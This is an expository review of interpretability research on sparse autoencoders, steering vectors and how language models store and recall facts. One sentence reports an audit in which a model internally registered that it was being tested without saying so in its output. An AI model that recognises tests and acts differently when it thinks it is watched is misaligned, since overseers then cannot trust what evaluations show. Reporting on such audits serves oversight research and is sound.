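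Chen, Engels and Tegmark reduce the damage by adjusting the language model instead of the SAE. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, they freeze a trained SAE and make small changes to the model until it gives nearly its original output with the SAE in place. The adjusted model works well with the SAE's latents and may be more useful to study, but studying it can't show that the original model used those latents.

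### Latents in a network that knows nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs similar tests, in which researchers apply a method to a network that can't contain what they are looking for.

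Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the random models, using 100 million tokens and 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent.

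In the largest model, the description scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction measures were also often similar. The description scores fell almost to chance in only one version, where the model kept its trained weights but received a fresh random vector every time a token appeared.

This last version suggests an explanation. A random transformer has learned nothing, but it still gives each token a consistent vector and passes a scrambled form of that vector to later layers. Most words are rare, so these vectors already look like sparse features. A latent for the word "serendipitous", for example, is easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues support this explanation with a toy example in which a random network largely preserves the sparse structure of its input. They also consider whether random networks add sparse structure, and do not settle which explanation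 is right.

Heap and colleagues allow that the SAE may have been right about the random network, since the network really does represent which token it is reading. They also found that the variety of tokens that activate a latent distinguishes trained models from random ones. In trained models this variety increases from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents stand for more abstract things. In random models the latents still activate on only one or a few tokens in later layers.

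The scores of trained and random models don't always overlap, either. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues' scores separated trained from random one-layer models. Another group found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single rare inputs, so a network doesn't represent them without training.

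Results from random networks therefore mainly weaken the argument that SAEs must have found the model's features because their latents have good descriptions. A latent that already exists before training can't be evidence of learning, whatever its label. This problem doesn't affect steering tests, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends finer controls, such as randomizing a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint.

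### Days of the week

SAEs also assume that each feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one. They call a feature irreducible if no shift and rotation splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would count as two features if they varied independently. A circle can't be split this way, because its two coordinates constrain each other.

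Researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then changed the position on the circle to that of a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 and 10 of 144 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with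 it.

An SAE would have trouble representing a feature that forms a continuous circle. If one latent is active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave a squared error of up to 19%, and 50 leave up to 0.4%. Adding latents would always reduce this error, so the result would look like feature splitting even though there was only one feature.

But the days may not form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between the days represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

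Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day before the model predicted the hour at which a train leaves. This changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector equally far along the direction that separates late times from early ones, which is nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle of days, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

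Prompts that are unsure about the day don't fill the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector moved inwards along the line for one of the days, much as a weaker feature would. When the researchers steered at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. They are cautious about the steering result because it partly reflects the day names among the possible outputs, and nobody fully understands why some regions are less sensitive.

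On this evidence, seven separate latents would describe the days of the week quite well. Their directions are far from perpendicular, and neighbours overlap by about 0.6, but usually only one day is active at a time. The circular arrangement still matters for the arithmetic, and continuous features such as colour might behave differently. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they hadn't found more interpretable features of this kind.

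### A thousand animals, fifty attributes

Even if every feature is a single direction, the features might not all fit into one dictionary. In a second argument, Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space of attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others that deal with allergies read the furriness direction, whatever the animal.

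The model uses both sets of features, and a dot product can read each of them. But the activation vector equals both the sum of the attribute vectors and the elephant vector, so adding the two descriptions together would count everything twice. An SAE can include all 1,050 directions and split the activation between them, say half to "elephant" and half to the attributes, but then no latent has the value that any circuit reads. Every circuit in the resulting diagram would have dozens of connections to unrelated features.

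One critic replied that such a model has no real elephant feature, because it can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. The critic argued that a tiny pink elephant and a tiny pink rabbit should be distinguished by separate labels for the animals. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction is nearly perpendicular to any single attribute, with an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so the model could add "tiny" to it and read both. The critic is right that a label would be more flexible. Whether real models have such labels is an empirical question, but Bushnaq's argument only requires that some circuits read whole animals and others read attributes, which seems likely. Bushnaq proposes decomposing the weights first to see which directions the circuits read and write.

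### One vector at four strengths

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) steered common language models to test whether features add and scale. He used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards any of four tasks, depending only on the vector's length. One of these tasks was writing with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steer well for their own task but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

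Ordinary neurons make both results possible. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the vector, three ReLU neurons can compute

$$\text{ReLU}(\alpha-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(\alpha-2) + \text{ReLU}(\alpha-3).$$

The combined output of several neurons can be zero except when their input is between 1 and 3, with a peak at 2, so it could switch a behaviour on at one strength and off again at a higher one. A neuron with a threshold of 1.5 does not respond to either of two vectors that each give it an input of 1, but it responds to their sum. It could then cancel the two vectors' original effects and produce a different one. With thousands of numbers to adjust, gradient descent can search for vectors that activate the right neurons.

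The experiments refute the idea that any direction that steers a model must represent one concept, with more of the direction meaning more of the concept. They also show that combining two tested steering vectors can be unsafe even when each works well alone. They don't show how a model writes its own features. As Elhage and colleagues state the hypothesis, the activation is a sum of feature directions, and later layers can use that sum in any way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear but objects to relying on linearity.

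One could object that the vectors are artificial because they came from optimization rather than from text. Hewitt disagrees that averages of activations or SAE directions are more natural, and asks critics to define "natural". One possible definition would include only directions and strengths that occur in the model's activations on ordinary text. If the four-task vector met that definition, and the text that produced it at each strength went with the matching behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

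This problem affects SAE steering less, because an SAE learns its latents without using the model's behaviour, whereas Hewitt's vectors were made to produce particular behaviour. Still, a latent that steers the model successfully at one strength may not have the same meaning at another.

Steering vectors and SAE latents for the same concept don't seem to match very well. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla put steering vectors for 950 concepts through SAEs for Gemma-2-2B-IT. The latent for the right concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, for all four steering methods and all five layers. This could mean that steering vectors don't encode the concepts, that the latents don't, or that the test was unfair to both. It may be unfair because an SAE learns from whole activation vectors, while a steering vector is typically a change to one. That change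 may include subtracting features, and the encoder's ReLU can't represent negative amounts. *Methodological disaster zone* reports that SAEs also do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering and for detecting concepts. For subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of SAE latents.

Some researchers have given up the dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Other methods supported this finding. Descriptions in words can express relations and several levels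 of detail at once, so they avoid Bushnaq's problem with the animals. They can still be plausible but false, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth.

### Comparing two networks

When superposition makes two networks with the same features look different, the cause lies in the overlaps between feature directions, as Liu and colleagues show in their 2026 paper on representational similarity. Let $G$ be the table of dot products between all pairs of features in a network. For independent features of equal variance, two standard similarity measures both come out at approximately

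$$\frac{\sum_{ij} G^a_{ij}\,G^b_{ij}}{\|G^a\|\,\|G^b\|},$$

where $\|G\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula contains nothing about which features a network can recover.

For example, suppose two networks each store the same four features in two dimensions, as two pairs of opposite directions. The first network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the second pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each table has four entries of 1 on its diagonal and four of −1 elsewhere, but the −1s are in different places. The similarity is therefore 4/8 = 0.5, although the networks represent the same features.

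Two other networks have three dimensions each and represent their features without overlap. One represents features 1, 2 and 3, and the other represents features 2, 3 and 4. Their similarity is 2/3, so they look more alike than the two networks with identical features. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in simulations when the networks with identical features were more heavily compressed.

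In simulations where the features are known, SAEs recovered most of the lost similarity. Their improvement in real networks is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues took two kinds of image model, DINO and CLIP, and measured how well one model's SAE latents predicted the other's activations. But they trained the SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's. The SAEs also had a nonlinear encoder and twice as many latents as there were raw dimensions. With these advantages, the latents might well predict better than the raw activations even without superposition. A fair control would give the raw activations an equally large nonlinear expansion, trained on the same task.

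Under the formula, networks can also look alike if they arrange their features in the same way, and there is some evidence that language models do. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's vector for "France", rotated it, multiplied it by a constant, and substituted it for another model's vector for "Germany". The second model then answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of Germany. Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate for such transfers was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model.

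If each model packed ten independent features into every dimension in its own random way, the best linear map between two models would capture only about a tenth of the variation, and a rotation would do no better. The transfers are therefore evidence against completely arbitrary packing, at least for the vectors tested. They are consistent with the toy networks trained on correlated inputs, which arranged their features similarly from run to run. But vectors for well-known subjects probably depend mostly on common, strongly related features. Rotations that used only 256 dimensions per model kept a median of 74% of the accuracy, so most of what the test measures fits into a small part of the stream. Rare features could still be in different places in each model.

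## Whether real models store facts the way an associative memory does

If a language model stores facts the way Kohonen's matrix does, the number it can store should grow in proportion to its number of parameters, and facts with similar keys should interfere with each other. Recall should fade gradually as neurons are removed, and no fact should have its own location. Researchers have tested versions of all four predictions on trained models, but a result that matches a prediction is weak evidence for this kind of storage if other kinds would produce it too.

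### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. Specifying one person's details takes about 48 bits, and the name takes about 7 more if there are a million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2-style models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one biography for every 27 parameters. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

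Other experiments give different constants, depending on the setup. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, and found at least 2 bits per adapter parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the largest dataset, the same measure gave zero for several smaller models because it counts only sequences that pass a threshold, and none did.

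Nobody knows how many bits real facts contain. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead asked 93 open models questions from seven tiers of obscurity, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Storage proportional to model size would produce roughly this trend if each tenfold increase in capacity let a model store facts that are rarer by a constant factor. But the procedure partly built in the trend by dropping any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge depended more on total parameters than on the parameters used for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern in their synthetic data, where a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time but had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size.

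Proportional growth isn't evidence for associative memory in particular, because any system that stores random facts efficiently, including a plain list on a disk, needs space in proportion to their number. The number of bits stored per parameter is more informative. By the threshold formula, a single matrix with random keys and values holds about 0.7 bits per entry, or about 1.1 for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with the conjectured correction. Models that store 2 bits per parameter are therefore storing facts more efficiently than a sum of outer products of random vectors would. They might have a nonlinear associative memory, for which the theorems don't give the constants, or they might have learned useful embeddings.

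### Facts in the embedding table

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form subject, relation, object, with a separate token for each entity. They searched for the narrowest model that could learn all the facts. A model 19 dimensions wide was enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits and the model has about 321,000 parameters, so it stores 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the figure from the biographies.

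But 99% of those parameters are in the embedding table, and only 4,617 are attention and MLP weights. If those weights held the facts, each would have to hold about 150 bits. An ordinary floating-point number has 32, so most of the information has to be in the embeddings.

A model finds a row in its embedding table by the token's number, which is an address, so the table isn't an associative memory. When every subject is a single token, the model can store facts about the subjects much as an ordinary computer would.

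When there are few entities and many relations, a smaller share of the parameters is in the embedding table. Basareh and colleagues also spread 9,216 facts over 144 entities and 64 relations. The narrowest model in this setting had 46 dimensions, with nearly three-quarters of its 36,000 parameters outside the embedding table. It stored about 1.8 bits per parameter, compared with 2.2 when the same number of facts covered 9,216 entities with one relation. Training seems able to use parameters both inside and outside the table, with a modest difference in efficiency.

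Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors for its attributes. The embedding of "France" would contain a "Paris" part for the capital and a "euro" part for the currency. Because the facts are already in the embedding, the MLP only has to select the part that matches the relation in the question. They prove that embeddings with about $6R\log N$ dimensions are enough for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, with an MLP whose width also grows only logarithmically with $N$.

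They then trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects and froze them. They invented new facts and replaced the subjects' embeddings with ones calculated to encode the new answers. The frozen MLP gave many of the right answers. An MLP that had stored the old facts as keys and values could not have done this, so the result clearly distinguishes the two accounts, at least for toy models.

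In a real model, names such as "Marie Curie" span several tokens and have no row of their own. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore read the residual stream at the last token of each name in five pretrained models. Linear probes could often predict a person's attributes from it. On a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first, the probes averaged 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the network.

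The attributes are present in a readable form, but something in the lower layers must have supplied much of that information. An associative memory could supply it, using the combination of tokens in the name as the key, and a selector could then read the result. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of recall. However, the probes don't show that the model uses the information in this way.

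### What happens when someone changes a fact

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues built the best-known test of interference in 2022, although they meant it as an editing tool. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's down projection $W$ as Kohonen's memory. The key $k_*$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and the value is what the MLP adds to the stream. To move the tower to Rome, ROME first finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the matrix to

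$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix and the keys have length 1, this fraction is the overlap between the keys. A key with an overlap of 0.3 receives 30% of the edit. An overlap of 0.02 is harmless by itself, but a thousand edits with overlaps of that size and random signs would together shift an unrelated fact by about 0.63 times the size of a full edit.

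ROME often worked on paraphrases of the edited fact, but it also had side effects. In 2023 Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome and found that the model also tended to associate unrelated subjects with Rome when a prompt mentioned the Louvre.

In "Knowledge in Superposition" (2024), Chenhui Hu and colleagues extended the formula to a series of edits. The extra interference disappears only if the keys are perpendicular after the correction by $C$. In many pretrained models, they found that most pairs of facts overlapped very little while a few overlapped strongly. They concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

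That conclusion is a bit too strong. Some of ROME's failures were sudden collapses after a single edit, which Akshat Gupta and colleagues traced in 2024 to an inconsistency in how the code used the key vectors. The collapses stopped when they fixed it. Using edits as evidence is also circular, because ROME adds an outer product to a matrix, and the spillover formula then holds however the model stored its original facts. The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured show what a Kohonen-style edit will disturb, but they don't show that the model learned to store facts that way in training.

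Roi Cohen and colleagues reported in 2023 that editing methods also often fail to update the consequences of an edited fact. After an edit changes who someone's mother is, for example, the model may still give the old answer about that person's siblings. This would be expected if an edit changes a single entry, but odd if the model worked out its answers from a consistent picture of the world. Again, though, the failure is partly due to the editing method.

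Studying errors from ordinary training avoids this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues trained models that were too narrow to learn all the facts and classified their mistakes. In 78–84% of the errors, the model gave another fact about the right subject, as if it had answered "euro" when asked for the capital of France, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. Among models of similar accuracy, the share was 84% with learned embeddings and 39% with embeddings fixed at random values.

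Both accounts predict some of these confusions. In a matrix memory whose key is the sum of a subject and a relation, the keys for "France, capital" and "France, currency" have an overlap of one-half. The accounts therefore differ in degree, which makes a pretrained model's errors harder to interpret without something to compare them with. Ravfogel and colleagues leave that test for later.

### Removing neurons a few at a time

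Suppose 1,000 neurons store 1,000 facts and we switch off 100 of the neurons at random. If each fact has its own neuron, 100 facts disappear and the other 900 are unaffected. If every neuron helps store every fact, the score of each right answer drops by about a tenth, but hardly any answers change.

Removing neurons also shrinks the noise, but more slowly than it shrinks the right answer's score. If a fraction $q$ of the neurons remains, the score falls to $q$ times its old value and the noise to $\sqrt{q}$ times, so the ratio of score to noise falls to $\sqrt{q}$ times its old value. If the right answer starts 8 standard deviations above the average wrong one, its lead falls to 7.6 after a tenth of the neurons are removed, 5.7 after half, and 3.6 after 80%. With 1,000 candidates, more than a third of the answers would be wrong after the 80% loss.

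The model's answer about any single fact still changes all at once, when a wrong candidate becomes more probable than the right one. A gradual decline can appear only in the model's probabilities or in an average over many facts. This is easy to miss when researchers test whether removing some set of neurons "breaks" a fact.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represent related concepts, and together they form several interpretable paths to the answer. This is evidence against each fact being stored in a single neuron. It is consistent with a distributed memory, but also with a small set of interpretable, redundant neurons.

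The relatedness is harder to reconcile with the densest kind of associative memory. In the construction by Nichani and colleagues, every neuron's output vector mixes the answers to all the stored facts. The output vectors of the most influential neurons for one fact would point somewhat towards its answer by chance, but just as much towards many other answers. By contrast, the "John" neuron's output has one meaning, even though two facts depend on its weights, one about a password cracker and one about a Gospel.

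In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues silenced the handful of neurons in BERT that seemed to matter most for each fact, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. The pruning experiments by inneratom-ai removed much larger sets of neurons, but measured the average loss over all text, which a rare fact barely affects. Researchers need to measure how well a model predicts each of many separate facts as random neurons are removed, and compare the resulting curves with those for grammatical predictions matched for frequency.

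Rounding the weights can also damage a memory, because it changes every weight slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of capacity when they stored each weight in 8 bits. With 4 bits, capacity fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, or about 35% of the original. Kohonen's plain sum would withstand rounding much better. Keeping only the sign of each entry multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by about 0.8, because a number drawn from a bell curve has a correlation of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ with its sign. Capacity scales with the square of that ratio, so 64% would survive with one bit per weight. The comparison is rough because errors can build up over a transformer's layers. Still, trained models seem to pack more information into their weights than a plain sum does, and to be less robust as a result.

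### Looking for a fact's location

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit the model. They added noise to the subject's embeddings until the model stopped producing the fact, then restored one internal vector at a time from an undisturbed run. Restoring the output of the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token was especially effective at recovering the fact, which suggested that those layers retrieve it.

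In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing helps identify where to edit, and found that it mostly doesn't. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little effect, and once the edited layer was known, the tracing result barely improved predictions of whether the edit would succeed.

The residual stream makes this less surprising. If a middle layer adds "Paris" to the stream, an edit to an earlier or later layer can add enough "Rome" to override it, provided the edited layer comes before the layers that read the answer. An edit can therefore change the model's output without changing the layer that stores the fact. This also makes ROME's success weaker evidence for the key-value interpretation of MLPs.

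In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tried to trace, neuron by neuron, how a model uses an athlete's name to look up which of three sports the athlete played. The early MLP layers combined the tokens of the name and produced a direction representing the sport, which later attention heads could read. The team narrowed the lookup down to those layers but couldn't break it into steps that a person could follow. Some neurons had a clear effect, including one that promoted baseball and suppressed American football, but these weren't enough to explain the whole lookup.

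A table with one neuron per athlete should have been easy to find, so failing to find one is some evidence against local storage. It's weaker evidence for superposition, because the search may have failed because the tools were poor. The researchers pointed out that arbitrary facts give a network no rule to learn, so there's no reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps. Shone and Dunlap's greater success may come from looking at what neurons write, or from the position of their "John" neuron in layer 28, close to the output, where recall has mostly finished.

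Models can store facts without MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models that had none, and after 1,000 exposures these models also stored close to 2 bits per parameter. This agrees with Nichani and colleagues' theorem that attention weights can replace MLP weights. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models store facts in both kinds of weights.

None of this distinguishes a distributed memory from a network with several copies of each fact or a long chain of steps. All three would make it hard to find a single location for a fact, or to delete it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

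### More than a list of pairs

The capacity theorems treat facts as arbitrary, but real facts have patterns. Basareh and colleagues tested two such patterns. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric, like "sibling of", so each fact implied another. In the other, one relation combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". Models needed fewer dimensions for either dataset than for random facts. A memory that gave each fact its own independent entry would gain nothing from such patterns.

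That advantage appeared only after an extensive search over training settings. When the researchers tuned just the learning rate and batch size, structured facts took as much room as random ones. A model can therefore behave like a list of pairs because of its training, even if its architecture allows more compact storage.

The effect of depth also departs from the simple picture. With the width fixed at 8, models with more layers memorized more facts, but the number of facts grew more slowly than the number of layers. In one curve that fits the results, the number of facts grows as the number of layers to the power 0.65, so doubling the layers would let a model memorize about 57% more facts. The deeper models might have improved with longer training.

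Recall also takes several steps, which must happen in order. To name the mother of someone's wife, a model has to identify the wife before it can look up her mother. Ravfogel and colleagues give a construction in which each layer has its own full lookup table, so that the second step can use the result of the first. The alternative is to store every two-step answer in the subject's embedding, which needs far more dimensions. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids both the full table in each layer and the extra dimensions, because the wife's name becomes a new token and the model can start again from her embedding. A single associative memory can follow the steps in order because its output can be fed back in any number of times.

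Language models can recall some facts more reliably in one direction than the other, which gives the analogy some support. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. A memory that maps keys to values has the same limitation if the network can only run forwards. Ordinary next-token training might also explain the result, since the training text mostly mentions the celebrity first.

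Recall can depend on how a prompt is worded, which wouldn't be expected if a model looked facts up in a table by subject and relation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, note that a model trained on "The capital of X is Y" may fail when the prompt is "The capital of X:". They first trained one model on facts in five forms and another on the same facts as plain statements, then taught both models new facts using statements alone. The two models recalled the new facts almost equally well when prompted with statements, but their recall differed sharply on the other forms.

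The model with varied training had more similar internal states just before the answer for two forms of the same question. Changing that state could make the model recall a fact it had already learned or prevent it from doing so. This is how a key should behave, since a cue too far from the stored key retrieves nothing. But the same change also worked for other facts and for other relations, such as currencies instead of capitals. Part of the state therefore seems to control retrieval in general, and a model can learn that part before it has seen the facts it will retrieve.
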